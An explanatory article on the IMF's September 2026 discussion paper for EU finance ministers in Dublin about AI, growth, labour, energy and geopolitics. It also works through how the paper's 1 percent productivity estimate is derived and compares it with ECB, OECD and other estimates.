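# The IMF's September 2026 paper for EU finance ministers on AI, growth and economic strains

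## What the IMF told EU finance ministers in Dublin

*The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026) is an eleven-page discussion paper on what artificial intelligence may do to European economies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and advises its member countries on economic policy, prepared it for a meeting of the European Union's finance ministers in Dublin on 18 and 19 September 2026. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's Managing Director, presented its analysis on the second day.

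In the Dublin paper, the IMF estimates that AI could raise productivity in Europe by about 1 percent over five years. It also warns that AI could displace workers, widen gaps within and between countries, overload local power grids, leave Europe dependent on foreign suppliers and make cyberattacks worse. The paper mainly summarises earlier IMF studies and was meant to start a discussion. IMF staff write that the overall implications for productivity, demand for labour, inequality and public finances "remain highly uncertain".

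### The economic setting

The ministers met at a difficult time for European economies. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Geannoteerde agenda Eurogroep en informele Ecofinraad 18 en 19 september 2026* (2026), a briefing for parliament before the meeting, cited a European Commission forecast that the euro area would grow 0.9 percent in 2026 and 1.2 percent in 2027. Inflation had risen to 2.9 percent in July, mostly because of energy. The Cypriot newspaper Politis reported in *ECOFIN Ministers Back October Target for EU Markets Reform Package* that oil had fallen almost to its pre-war price after the United States and Iran reached a peace agreement in mid-June, but rose sharply again when fighting resumed in July. Euronews led its preview of the Dublin meeting, *Energy crunch looms over EU finance talks* (2026), with concerns about energy.

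Governments had little money to respond with. Interest rates on long-term government bonds had risen to levels not seen in Europe since the euro crisis, the Dutch ministry noted, and investors had to absorb a growing supply of debt from both public deficits and the AI investment boom. Days before the meeting, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, president of the Eurogroup (the forum of euro area finance ministers), said that growth had held up better than first feared. But he expected governments to have less room to spend as the demands of defence, ageing and climate change grew, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurogroup sets goals amid economic hurdles of inflation, ageing and AI* (2026).

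For their previous informal meeting, in Nicosia in May, the ministers had a background paper from the EU Council Presidency. *The urgent need to strengthen Europe’s long-term competitiveness* (2026) had already named persistently low productivity growth as a central cause of the EU's competitiveness gap. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. A bakery where ten people bake 1,000 loaves a day produces 100 loaves per worker. If it hires an eleventh person and bakes 1,100, its output has grown but its labour productivity has not. European growth in 2026 looked similar. The Dutch ministry cited a finding by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that this growth came mainly from a larger supply of labour. Because its population is ageing, Europe cannot count on the labour supply continuing to grow.

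The IMF's 1 percent refers to a stricter measure, total factor productivity (TFP). If the bakery buys a second oven and its ten workers now bake 1,300 loaves, labour productivity rises by 30 percent, but much of that comes from the new oven. TFP growth is only the part that extra labour and capital cannot explain, such as the 50 more loaves the bakery might get from the same staff and oven by planning shifts better. The IMF's estimate comes to about 0.2 percent a year over five years. That would hardly transform an economy, but it is not trivial next to a growth forecast of 0.9 percent.

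### Two days at Dublin Castle

In Dublin, ministers could not adopt anything the IMF recommended, because the meeting was an informal Ecofin. At formal sessions of Ecofin, the Economic and Financial Affairs Council, the finance ministers of the 27 member states adopt laws and take binding decisions. In July, for instance, they approved revised recovery plans for several countries, Politis reported. At an informal Ecofin, the country that holds the EU's six-month rotating presidency invites the ministers and central bank governors to talk. The official event page from the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Informal meeting of Economic and Financial Affairs ministers (ECOFIN)*, describes "an open exchange of views". The Dutch ministry's agenda lists the AI item as an "exchange of views" and its decision-making procedure as "not applicable".

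Simon Harris, Ireland's finance minister and Tánaiste (deputy prime minister), hosted the ministers, and Gabriel Makhlouf, governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, hosted the governors. A photograph in The Irish Times' *EU cannot fall behind US again in latest tech revolution, commissioner warns* (2026) shows that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, was also at Dublin Castle.

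AI was the last item on the programme. The EU Council Presidency's *Annotated Agenda* (2026) lists a Friday lunch for ministers to discuss the competitiveness of European banks, then a three-hour session on financial innovation for ministers and governors. The session's presenters were Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Pablo Hernández de Cos, general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The Council of the EU's *Eurogroup* (2026) records that the Eurogroup also met that day and discussed productivity and growth in the euro area.

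The AI session, titled "Future-proofing the Economy – the Impact of AI", ran from 09:30 to 12:30 on Saturday. Georgieva was to speak first. Participants would then split into breakout groups by theme before reconvening for a wider discussion. The background documents were an issues note from the Irish presidency and the IMF's paper. The finance ministers of Switzerland, Canada and Ukraine took part as guests, according to the Luxembourg finance ministry's account in Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Champions ‘Strength’ of Financial Sector at ECOFIN Meeting* (2026).

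The papers reached the public through the Dutch parliament. The Dutch finance ministry's first briefing to parliament listed no document for the AI item, because the Irish presidency had not yet circulated any. On 8 September the finance minister forwarded the missing material. In his covering letter, *Nazending Presidency Issues Notes informele Ecofinraad 18 en 19 september 2026*, Heinen (2026) explained that the presidency had shared it after the agenda went out. The letter lists only the presidency's issues notes as an enclosure. The IMF paper was probably sent with them, since the same Dutch website for political documents holds all three texts.

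### The paper and its four notes

The IMF put no authors' names on the Dublin paper, which consists of a two-page introduction, four short notes "to facilitate discussions" and a list of references. All fifteen references are to the IMF's own work, from a 2010 description of its model of the world economy to a study of European electricity markets that it had not yet published. The charts use statistics from Eurostat, the OECD and others, but the IMF cites no outside research. This does not make the findings wrong, but the ministers were reading one institution's view of a contested subject. The best-known figures are also older than the paper. The estimate of exposed jobs dates from 2024, and the estimates of productivity and world growth date from 2025. The paper also shows signs of haste. The heading on a chart of countries' AI preparedness scores gives the unit as "percent of GDP", which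 must be a mistake, because the scores come from an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and integration, and regulation.

The IMF produced its productivity estimate by simulating several scenarios for each country and averaging across Europe. The outcome depends on how quickly firms and governments adopt AI, and the calculation assumes that each economy keeps its present structure. The IMF says gains over a longer period are "typically larger" but even more uncertain. It says AI would affect countries differently because some are better prepared, some have more of the service industries in which AI is immediately useful, and some have easier access to chips, data centres and technology from partner countries. Uneven gains could raise the risk of social unrest or conflict.

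#### Labour

The labour note uses researchers' scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, meaning how far its tasks overlap with what AI can do. A payroll clerk, who spends the day reading forms, checking figures and writing standard letters, has high exposure, while a roofer has very little. The scores do not show whether AI will help the worker or take over the work. The IMF estimates that about 60 percent of workers in advanced European economies are in highly exposed occupations, compared with 45 percent in emerging Europe and 40 percent worldwide.

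These groups do not match the EU. "Advanced Europe" includes 23 member states plus Britain, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland, while Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria are in the emerging group with Russia, Turkey and others. The ministers therefore had no figure for the EU as a whole.

About half of the highly exposed jobs also score high on complementarity, the likelihood that AI will assist the worker instead of replacing them. The IMF's examples are judges and managers. Clerical jobs and some retail jobs score low, and the IMF considers workers in them at relatively high risk of displacement. It expects graduates to cope better than others. Young people may find it easier than older workers to change career, but AI is taking over some of the routine tasks that people used to start their careers with, and the IMF does not say which effect will be larger. Women, who are more exposed on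 average, face both more risk and more opportunity than men.

All of these effects are potential. The IMF says only that it is uncertain how many jobs AI will create, replace or leave alone, and how fast workers will move between jobs. It recommends retraining, modernised unemployment insurance and easier movement of workers across borders.

#### The public sector

The second note's evidence is a set of possible uses of AI, most of them from technical manuals that IMF staff wrote for tax and customs administrations. AI could help a customs officer spot goods that a trader has deliberately mispriced, or help a tax officer gather what is known about a company under audit. It could also flag unusual patterns in public procurement or read through budget documents. The IMF does not estimate how much money these uses would raise or save, and it insists that such tools should supplement risk models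 built on human expertise.

The only measurements in the note concern tax. If AI replaces some workers, a larger share of national income will go to the owners of capital, and governments that rely on taxing wages will collect less. Some tax systems may already encourage firms to replace workers. IMF researchers compared the effective tax rate on new software and computers with the rate on new buildings in 85 economies. They chose buildings for comparison because they regard them as a complement to labour, since an office is of little use without people in it. Where the rate on software is lower, firms have a tax incentive to buy labour-saving equipment. The IMF wants governments to examine such distortions without discouraging innovation.

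#### Energy

Data centres already use around 3 percent of Europe's electricity, and the IMF expects a substantial increase. Its size will depend on how fast AI spreads, how much of the computing takes place in Europe and how efficient the machines become. The main difficulty is local, because most data centres are clustered in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. These sites are close to customers and skilled staff but often far from the cheapest wind and solar power, and grids and substations take years to build.

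The IMF cites 2030 price projections from its unpublished electricity study, which compares the same rise in data-centre demand under today's partly separate national markets and under better integrated ones. Integration reduces the effect on prices because cheap power can flow to where demand is highest. The IMF also notes that taxes and levies have accounted for up to 40 percent of the gap between EU and American electricity prices in recent years, a share that governments could reduce without building new infrastructure.

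#### Geopolitics

The fourth note has the broadest scope and the most mixed evidence. It begins with a simulation using the IMF's model of the world economy. If AI raises TFP quickly, global output could be almost 4 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries, because advanced economies are more exposed to AI and better prepared for it.

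The paper discusses Europe's dependence on foreign AI without putting numbers on it. The main developers are in the United States and China. If Europe lost access to their leading models, costs could rise sharply and European users would have less capable AI. No single firm has much reason to pay for a European alternative in advance, even though everyone would benefit from one in a crisis. The IMF suggests that governments consider targeted support and weigh the costs carefully.

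The note ends with financial stability, drawing on a May 2026 IMF blog post by three staff members. Banks and markets share software, cloud services and payment networks, so an attacker with AI tools could exploit one weakness in many institutions and countries at once. Widespread use of AI in trading might also speed up market movements and amplify shocks. The IMF again does not estimate the likelihood or cost. It recommends cyber stress tests and more information sharing between countries, and adds that AI can also strengthen defences.

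Throughout the paper, the IMF recommends completing the EU's single market for goods, services, capital and labour, where many national barriers remain. It had already been recommending this, as it acknowledges when it writes that AI "sharpens the urgency of existing priorities".

#### The Reuters report

Most people who heard of the paper will have done so through a Reuters story. Strupczewski (2026), in *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains*, correctly reported the estimates for productivity, exposed jobs and electricity, as well as the call for deeper integration. He also linked the paper to similar warnings from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. But the story omits the public-sector note, along with the warning about cyberattacks and financial shocks. It also doesn't mention that the IMF called the overall effects highly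 uncertain or that the figures come from earlier studies. The IMF judged that AI could complement workers in about half of the highly exposed jobs, but Strupczewski wrote that "some" could become more productive. He also made the IMF's position on investment in a European AI industry sound firmer than it was. Someone who read only the story would think the paper's findings were newer, gloomier and more certain than they were.

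### What the ministers said

The fullest account of the discussion is *UE não quer ficar para trás na IA, mas com regulamentação robusta* (2026), produced by the Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico with the news agency Lusa. It reports Georgieva's presentation secondhand, as described by Harris, who chaired the session. He said she told ministers that EU countries make little use of AI so far, for example in public services, but have certain strengths, such as developing new products. Neither point appears in the Dublin paper, whose public-sector note discusses what governments could do rather than how little they have done, so her presentation evidently went beyond the text ministers had received.

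Valdis Dombrovskis, the European commissioner for economy and productivity, was the most emphatic speaker afterwards. He argued that Europe had stood on the sidelines of the internet revolution and, unlike the United States, had produced no digital giants. This explained why, twenty years later, the EU was less productive than the US, above all in technology. He said AI might change productivity even more, and also the distribution of income, so the EU had to move from discussion to action. His argument differs somewhat from the IMF's, because he was talking largely about Europe's failure to build large technology companies, while the IMF's estimate covers the gains from using AI in Europe's existing economies. Any benefit from developing a European AI industry would presumably be additional to those gains.

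Dombrovskis also called for regulation. He said that ministers had discussed the need for a "concrete, workable and robust" framework for AI, as well as risks to supply chains, jobs and energy markets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU finance ministers eye banking overhaul as €11.2b costs expose inefficiencies* (2026). Many ministers reportedly shared his position. Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, had gone further on the Friday, when he favoured exploring an international agency to supervise and control AI. He spoke amid a wider argument over whether to slow the technology down, and some AI industry leaders were describing its risks as potentially catastrophic. The Dublin paper covers economic and financial risks, with social unrest and conflict as possible consequences, and does not discuss whether to slow AI down.

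Luxembourg's finance ministry said after the talks that Europe should develop AI that complements human judgement without replacing it, which is close to the IMF's advice to tax offices. According to The Irish Times' *French minister wants Ireland to share its technology tax billions* (2026), the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, who was in Dublin for the talks, called for a fairer distribution across the EU of the tax that technology multinationals pay, much of which goes to Ireland.

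The Dutch government had set out a more reserved view than Dombrovskis or the IMF before the meeting. Its officials wrote that studies of individual tasks and firms find significant productivity gains, but that these do not yet show up in figures for whole economies, and that unemployment was not rising faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others. They also raised a danger that the IMF left out of the Dublin paper. Companies increasingly borrow to invest in AI, and optimism about AI has pushed up share prices, so disappointing results could hurt both the companies and the stock market.

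The session was informal, so it ended without a decision, and Dombrovskis said discussions would continue in the coming months. EU heads of government debated the subject in Dublin on 13 November (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). On 1 December the Eurogroup published a speech in which Pierrakakis described AI as three economic shocks at once, to investment, to productivity and to the distribution of income. The problem for governments, he said, is that the three may arrive at different times, because spending on data centres, chips and power networks has to come before many of the productivity gains (The Brussels Times, *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns*, 2026).

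## How the IMF arrives at a 1 percent productivity gain

The 1 percent in the Dublin paper comes from an IMF working paper of April 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of AI on total factor productivity in 31 countries: the 27 EU members plus Britain, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. They projected the gain from existing estimates, many of them American, of what AI can do, what it costs and how much labour it saves.

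The IMF's method comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used it in 2024 to estimate the effect of AI in the United States. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, so it is fairly easy to see why the estimated gain is so small.

### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu treats an economy as a fixed list of tasks carried out by people or machines. AI can make a task cheaper by replacing the worker, or by doing part of the work so that the worker finishes the rest sooner. The difference does not matter for TFP. An insurer that settles the same number of claims at lower cost has become more productive, whether it dismissed a clerk or gave the clerk better software.

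To get from single tasks to a whole economy, Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. For small improvements, a saving on one task raises economy-wide productivity by the size of the saving times the task's share of the economy. Suppose payroll work accounts for 2 percent of an economy's costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper. TFP then rises by 0.2 percent. Workers will also change jobs and prices will shift, but if markets are competitive and the improvements are small, these knock-on effects are too minor to matter. Adding up all the tasks gives:

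*TFP gain ≈ exposed share × adoption rate × cost saving*

The exposed share is the proportion of the economy's tasks, weighted by the wages paid for them, that AI could do or speed up. The adoption rate is the proportion of those exposed tasks for which AI costs a firm less than it saves. This is narrower than the everyday sense of AI adoption, which counts any firm that uses AI for anything. The cost saving is the average fall in the total cost of a task once a firm uses AI for it.

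For the United States, Acemoglu put the exposed share at 19.9 percent and the adoption rate at 23 percent. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent, the share of tasks in which AI would be both able to help and worth paying for. Based on experiments with workers, he assumed that AI reduces the labour cost of a task by 27 percent. Labour makes up only about 53 percent of output, so the total saving is roughly 15 percent. Multiplying that saving by the 4.6 percent of tasks gives about 0.7 percent, Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain for the whole American economy over ten years.

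The formula multiplies three numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and a low value for any one limits the result even if the others are high. For example, AI could be capable of half the work in an economy and still add very little if it were worth buying for only a small part of that work.

### From American to European numbers

Misch and colleagues first ran the calculation with Acemoglu's inputs and Europe's mix of industries and jobs. The gain came to almost 0.8 percent, slightly more than in the United States. They then replaced two of the three inputs and kept the third, the cost saving, unchanged.

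The IMF based the exposed share on scores by Eloundou and colleagues, who had a language model judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes. Acemoglu had used a stricter version of the same research, counting a task only if it scored at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The IMF's more generous version roughly doubles the exposed share.

The adoption rate took more work, because there were no European figures for the proportion of tasks that it would pay to hand to AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, does record how many firms use at least one of seven kinds of AI, from speech recognition to autonomous machines. In 2023 about 8 percent did. The authors looked for whatever best explained the differences between countries and sectors, using a standard regression:

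*y(i,j) = α(i) + γ(j) + β·x(i,j) + e(i,j)*

Here *y* is the percentage of firms that use AI in country *i* and sector *j*, and *x* is a possible explanation, such as wages. The terms *α* and *γ* capture what is specific to a country or a sector, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. Across 265 combinations of country and sector, pay explained AI use best. Each extra euro in the hourly wage was associated with a rise of 0.75 percentage points in the share of firms using AI, or 0.52 points without the country and sector terms. This makes sense, since a firm gains more from saving an hour of work when it pays more for that hour. Electricity prices, market concentration and the use of computers explained little. Sectors with more graduates used more AI, but apparently only because graduates are paid more.

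The estimate then uses wages to adapt Acemoglu's American adoption rate to Europe. The average EU wage was about €19.20 an hour in 2016, and American wages are assumed to be 50 percent higher, a difference of €9.60. Multiplying that difference by 0.52 gives 5 percentage points, which lowers the adoption rate from 23 percent to 18 percent for Europe. The 50 percent gap is a ten-year average, and it varies with exchange rates. In 2022, according to the paper's own figures, the average American wage was 77 percent above the European one. With that gap, the adoption rate would be about 15 percent, and the productivity gain would shrink in proportion.

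Wages also determine how far each country's figure is from the 18 percent average. The regression implies an average of 13.8 percent for 2023, so the IMF added 4.2 points to every country's figure to bring the average up to 18. Bulgaria goes from 4 percent to about 8, and Switzerland from 25 to about 29.

A weakness of this procedure is that the Eurostat data count firms, while the formula requires data on tasks. A firm that uses AI to transcribe meetings counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Misch and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the same forces drive both measures. That may be true of how countries rank, but it is harder to believe of the level, which still comes from Acemoglu.

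In the IMF's preferred scenario, AI raises productivity by 1.1 percent and affects an average of 6.8 percent of value added. The two figures are consistent only if the 6.8 percent already allows for adoption. In that case, with AI adopted for 18 percent of exposed tasks, about 38 percent of European tasks would be exposed. A 15 percent cost saving on the 6.8 percent then gives a gain of about 1.0 percent, close to the published number. The IMF is therefore considerably more optimistic than Acemoglu about what AI can do, and a little more pessimistic about how often Europeans will find it worth using.

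Misch and colleagues are also more optimistic than Acemoglu about timing, though their argument for this is weaker. The formula doesn't determine how long the gain will take. Acemoglu spread it over ten years, and Misch and colleagues spread it over five. They argue that AI's abilities and costs will probably change within a decade, and that over longer periods AI might transform the economy in ways the method cannot capture. These are good reasons not to use the formula for a ten-year forecast, but they don't show that firms will finish adopting AI in five years. The choice matters when comparing estimates, because spreading the same gain over ten years would halve the annual figure. Misch and colleagues concede that the gains could take longer.

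### Forty-four scenarios

The preferred scenario is one of 44. The IMF collected eleven measures of exposure and combined each with four adoption rates: the American 23 percent, a uniform 18 percent, and two versions of 18 percent that vary with wages.

The results vary widely. Norway gains 5.1 percent in the most favourable case and almost nothing in the least favourable. The middle half of the scenarios runs from 0.8 to 2.95 percent in Luxembourg and from about 0.3 to 0.7 percent in Romania. Countries with more to gain also face more uncertainty, because gains in a country with many banks and software firms depend more on how capable AI turns out to be. The average across countries seems to be unweighted, with Malta counting as much as Germany.

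These ranges don't give probabilities, because nobody has shown that the 44 scenarios are equally likely, and some are included mostly for completeness. One of the strictest exposure measures gives practically zero for countries such as Luxembourg and the Netherlands because their statistics list only broad groups of occupations.

The ranges are also too narrow in one respect, because all 44 scenarios use the same cost saving and an average adoption rate of either 18 or 23 percent. The spread therefore comes mainly from disagreement about what AI can do, and hardly reflects disagreement about how much it saves or how cheap it will become. Misch and colleagues chose the preferred scenario by judgement, partly because the Eloundou scores had appeared in a leading journal and other researchers cite them widely.

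### The estimated loss from regulation

The authors also asked how much of the gain regulation might cost. German firms had named it in a survey as the most important barrier to adopting AI. The simulation covers three kinds of rules:

- National licensing and training requirements, which reserve certain occupations for qualified people. They cover about 32 percent of occupational categories in Czechia but under 7 percent in Bulgaria.
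- The EU AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, which imposes duties on the developers of very large models and on "high-risk" uses such as decisions about jobs or immigration.
- Data privacy laws, which the authors assume matter most in information and communication, in finance, and in health and social work.

The IMF says it does not know how much these rules discourage firms from using AI. For illustration, it assumes that each rule halves AI exposure wherever it applies, the midpoint between no effect and a complete block. On that assumption, privacy laws reduce the productivity gain by 10 percent, and the AI Act and occupational rules reduce it by around 15 percent each. All three together reduce it by well over 30 percent, which would lower Europe's gain from 1.1 percent to less than 0.8 percent.

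The 15 percent loss depends on the assumption that the AI Act halves the exposure of the tasks it applies to. Halving exposure removes half of the gain from those tasks, so a 15 percent loss means that they supply about 30 percent of the total. With an assumed reduction of a tenth, the loss would have been 3 percent. The simulation shows how much of the potential gain lies in regulated work, but it offers no evidence on how far regulation holds that work back, so a minister who quoted the 15 percent as a finding about the Act's effect would be mistaken.

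Misch and colleagues could match only 366 of the 563 regulated professions in the European Commission's database to standard occupations, so they probably undercount licensing. But they also treat the AI Act as if it were fully in force, and assume that its rules on large models discourage the use of AI for every task that Acemoglu classified as hard, such as diagnosing a patient. They leave out the benefits of regulation, such as fewer costly failures, and say they have not done a cost-benefit analysis.

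The finding on occupational licensing may be the most useful one here. Licensing gets much less attention than the AI Act in debates about European competitiveness, but under the same assumption it reduces the productivity gain by about as much. Licensing rules are also national, so governments could change them without waiting for the EU.

### How the inputs have aged

The working paper was seventeen months old when the ministers met, and the data that went into it are older still.

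The exposure measures date from 2019 to 2024. One of them compares job descriptions with the text of AI patents, so it mainly reflects what inventors were working on before ChatGPT existed. Eloundou and colleagues offer three sets of scores, for AI as it stood, AI with some further software, and AI with all the further software they considered. The preferred scenario uses the middle set. All three sets are judgements about single tasks, with a person still in charge of the whole job.

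AI agents have since made that picture incomplete. In *AI and the euro area economy*, a March speech, European Central Bank (ECB) chief economist Lane (2026) described agents as systems that plan and carry out many steps with minimal human help. He dated their breakthrough to January 2026. As of late 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Misch and colleagues' high scenario, which assumes all the extra software, now looks at least as reasonable as their preferred one. In Luxembourg, more capable AI would more than double the gain.

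The labour saving of 27 percent also comes from early experiments. The trials listed in the paper mostly tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first version of a programming assistant. Their results ranged from 14 percent more customer problems solved per hour to 56 percent less time spent on a programming exercise. Newer systems can presumably save more on tasks that suit them. But the trials covered work where AI was an obvious help, so the average could be too high for other work.

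The adoption rate is the most outdated assumption. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, or software that interprets images. They asked how many visual tasks would justify the cost of a firm building, running and maintaining its own system, typically 2 to 3 million dollars. A bakery that wanted a camera to check its loaves would seldom recover that cost. But few firms now build their own systems. Most subscribe to a general model or buy software that includes one.

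Svanberg and colleagues estimated that if specialised providers built AI systems and rented them to many firms at once, AI would be cost-effective for around 80 percent of exposed tasks in the United States. Misch and colleagues translate this into 75 percent for Europe and note that the productivity gain would be about four times as large, or roughly 4.5 percent over five years (0.9 percent a year). They include the calculation in an appendix and mention it among their caveats, but not as one of their 44 scenarios. The Dublin paper gives ministers no indication that a different way of buying AI might quadruple the figure.

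I would not replace 1 percent with 4.5 percent, and neither do the authors.

The 75 percent covers tasks for which renting AI would be worthwhile, but a firm can take years to act on that. Still, the share of firms using AI rose from 8 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, according to EU data cited in IPE's *Macro brief*, a summary for investors.

Workers' own reports point the same way. In a speech on 4 December, quoted in EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026), ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said that more than half of euro area workers now use AI in their jobs and that the typical user reports saving about three hours a week. Three hours is about 8 percent of a 37-hour week, so the saving across the whole workforce would be around 4 percent of working time. Adjusting for labour's share of costs reduces that to roughly 2 percent, already about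 twice the IMF's five-year gain. But people are poor judges of how much time they save, and an hour saved adds to output only if someone uses it productively. Lane noted in March that results from individual workplaces were encouraging but the effect on whole economies remained "elusive".

### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu's method covers only existing tasks, so it leaves out new products, new industries and faster research. Misch and colleagues therefore expect larger gains in the longer term.

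The omission matters because faster research could raise the rate of productivity growth. The formula produces only a one-off rise in the level of productivity, and growth returns to its old rate once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable. In a later article, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that AI could add 1 percent a year to American labour productivity growth if one counts the new commercial knowledge it helps create. Over twenty years that would compound to about 22 percent. They expect Europe's gain to be substantial but smaller.

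The estimate also excludes gains from additional investment, because it covers only total factor productivity (TFP). If AI makes an office more productive, its owner has a reason to buy more computers, which would raise output per worker further.

Other omissions make the estimate too high, at least at first. The formula leaves out the cost of retraining staff, reorganising departments and running old and new systems side by side, and in it displaced workers in effect find new jobs immediately. Lane cited research on a "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology lowers measured productivity before raising it. For example, a firm that spends a year reorganising its records so that AI can use them pays for that work before it has anything extra to sell. These costs come early and the benefits of faster research come late, so the two may not cancel out within the IMF's five years.

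### How other estimates compare

Published estimates use different measures, and comparing them directly can mislead. Labour productivity figures are normally higher than TFP figures for the same technology, and there is a textbook rule for converting one into the other. If firms invest enough to keep their capital in line with output, then

*labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth ÷ labour's share of output*

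With the American labour share at 53.5 percent, TFP growth of 0.22 percent a year would eventually support labour productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a year. The rule is rough, and the investment takes time, but it shows that an estimate of labour productivity growth can be nearly twice an estimate of TFP growth even when both are based on the same view of AI.

The ECB's estimate is the closest comparison with the IMF's, since it also concerns TFP. In his March speech, Lane presented staff calculations for the euro area over ten years. In these, AI adds around 0.2 percentage points a year if it spreads as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and 0.3 to 0.4 points if it keeps spreading at roughly the pace of ChatGPT's first three years. Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) reported the upper end as an increase in productivity growth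 of "more than 4 percentage points over the next decade". This could be misread as an annual figure, which would be ten times too high.

Vujčić gave the same range in December, saying that fast and broad adoption would add 0.3 to 0.4 points a year and slower adoption roughly half as much (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*). He seems to have used the estimate Lane presented in March, so the two speeches should not count as independent support.

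The ECB's slow case, at about 0.2 points a year, looks almost identical to the IMF's estimate, but this is partly a coincidence. ECB staff assume that 40 to 50 percent of the economy is exposed to AI, that 40 percent of employees use it after ten years, and that it raises productivity in exposed tasks by 40 percent. A worker who produces 40 percent more per hour costs about 29 percent less per unit, which is close to Acemoglu's 27 percent. Lane did not set out the arithmetic, but putting the lower exposure figure and the American labour share into Acemoglu's formula gives about 2.4 percent over ten years, close to the ECB's slow case. The IMF assumes similar exposure and a similar cost saving but less than half the adoption. Its total gain is therefore less than half as large, but it is spread over half as many years, so the annual rates are similar.

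The ECB's slow case assumes that AI adoption takes ten years to reach 40 percent, but the ECB's own survey found that 40 percent of employees already used AI in 2025. However, the ECB's method appears to treat the share of employees who use AI as the share of suitable work they do with it, even though AI users include people who only ask a chatbot to polish an email once a week.

Several other economists have used Acemoglu's framework with different inputs. Antonin Bergeaud's central estimate for the euro area is 2.9 percent, which Lane gives as 0.29 percent a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed the assumptions for the United States and got a median estimate of 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. The OECD extended the method to include effects that spread between industries. Lane cites its range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for countries with high exposure and widespread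 adoption, such as the United States and Britain. According to IPE, the OECD's figures for Germany and France are 0.7 to 1.1 points. The OECD's figures are for labour productivity, and removing the effect of investment would lower the German and French range to roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points of TFP.

| Estimate | Economy | Measure | As published | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | TFP | 0.66 percent over ten years | 0.07 |
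| Misch and colleagues, preferred scenario | 31 European countries | TFP | 1.1 percent over five years | 0.2 |
| Misch and colleagues, firms rent AI | 31 European countries | TFP | About four times the preferred scenario | 0.9 |
| ECB staff, slow adoption (Lane) | Euro area | TFP | About 0.2 points a year | 0.2 |
| ECB staff, fast adoption (Lane) | Euro area | TFP | 0.3 to 0.4 points a year | 0.3 to 0.4 |
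| Bergeaud | Euro area | TFP | 2.9 percent in total | 0.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | United States | TFP | 0.68 points a year | 0.7 |
| OECD | High-exposure countries such as the US and Britain | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| OECD, via IPE | Germany and France | Labour productivity | 0.7 to 1.1 points a year | 0.7 to 1.1 |

Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is the figure in the version he published in 2025. Misch and colleagues cite 0.71 percent from the earlier draft.

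Studies outside this family give larger estimates. Goldman Sachs suggested in 2023 that AI could raise labour productivity growth by around 1.5 percentage points a year, and the consulting firm McKinsey estimated up to 3.4 points for AI combined with other automation. Two IMF studies from 2024 also gave higher figures, adding up to 0.8 points to annual growth, assuming that AI would shift workers and income about as much as past automation did. The ministers in Dublin saw only the IMF's later, lower estimate for Europe.

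### How fast could it go?

Most of the estimates in the table assume that AI will remain a tool that makes existing work somewhat cheaper. Some forecasters reject this assumption outright. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November. All the update's contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

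If they are right, the IMF's method fails within the five years it covers, because Misch and colleagues hold AI's abilities constant and Hulten's theorem applies only to small changes. AI that improved itself would change all three terms of the formula at once. Lane mentioned economic studies along these lines, in which computing power becomes a major input into research and growth accelerates well beyond the figures in the table.

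The opposing case is mostly about organisations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Tests can show whether a program works, but it can take years to find out whether a merger plan that looks excellent was a good one.

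The history of electrification partly supports them. Lane pointed out that factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and production around them. He also cited newer research showing that countries now adopt technologies faster than they used to. Most offices also need no new wiring for AI. Both points weaken the comparison with electricity, though redesigning a hospital's procedures is still slow.

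Economists have a further argument against explosive growth, which Lane called the "weakest link". Tasks that are hard to automate limit what the whole economy can produce. Suppose AI did the 38 percent of European tasks that the IMF's preferred scenario implies are exposed, at no cost, and everyone moved to the remaining 62 percent. If the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output could rise by at most about 60 percent. That limit is far above 1 percent, so the argument is a reason to doubt explosive growth but does not explain why the IMF's figure is so low.

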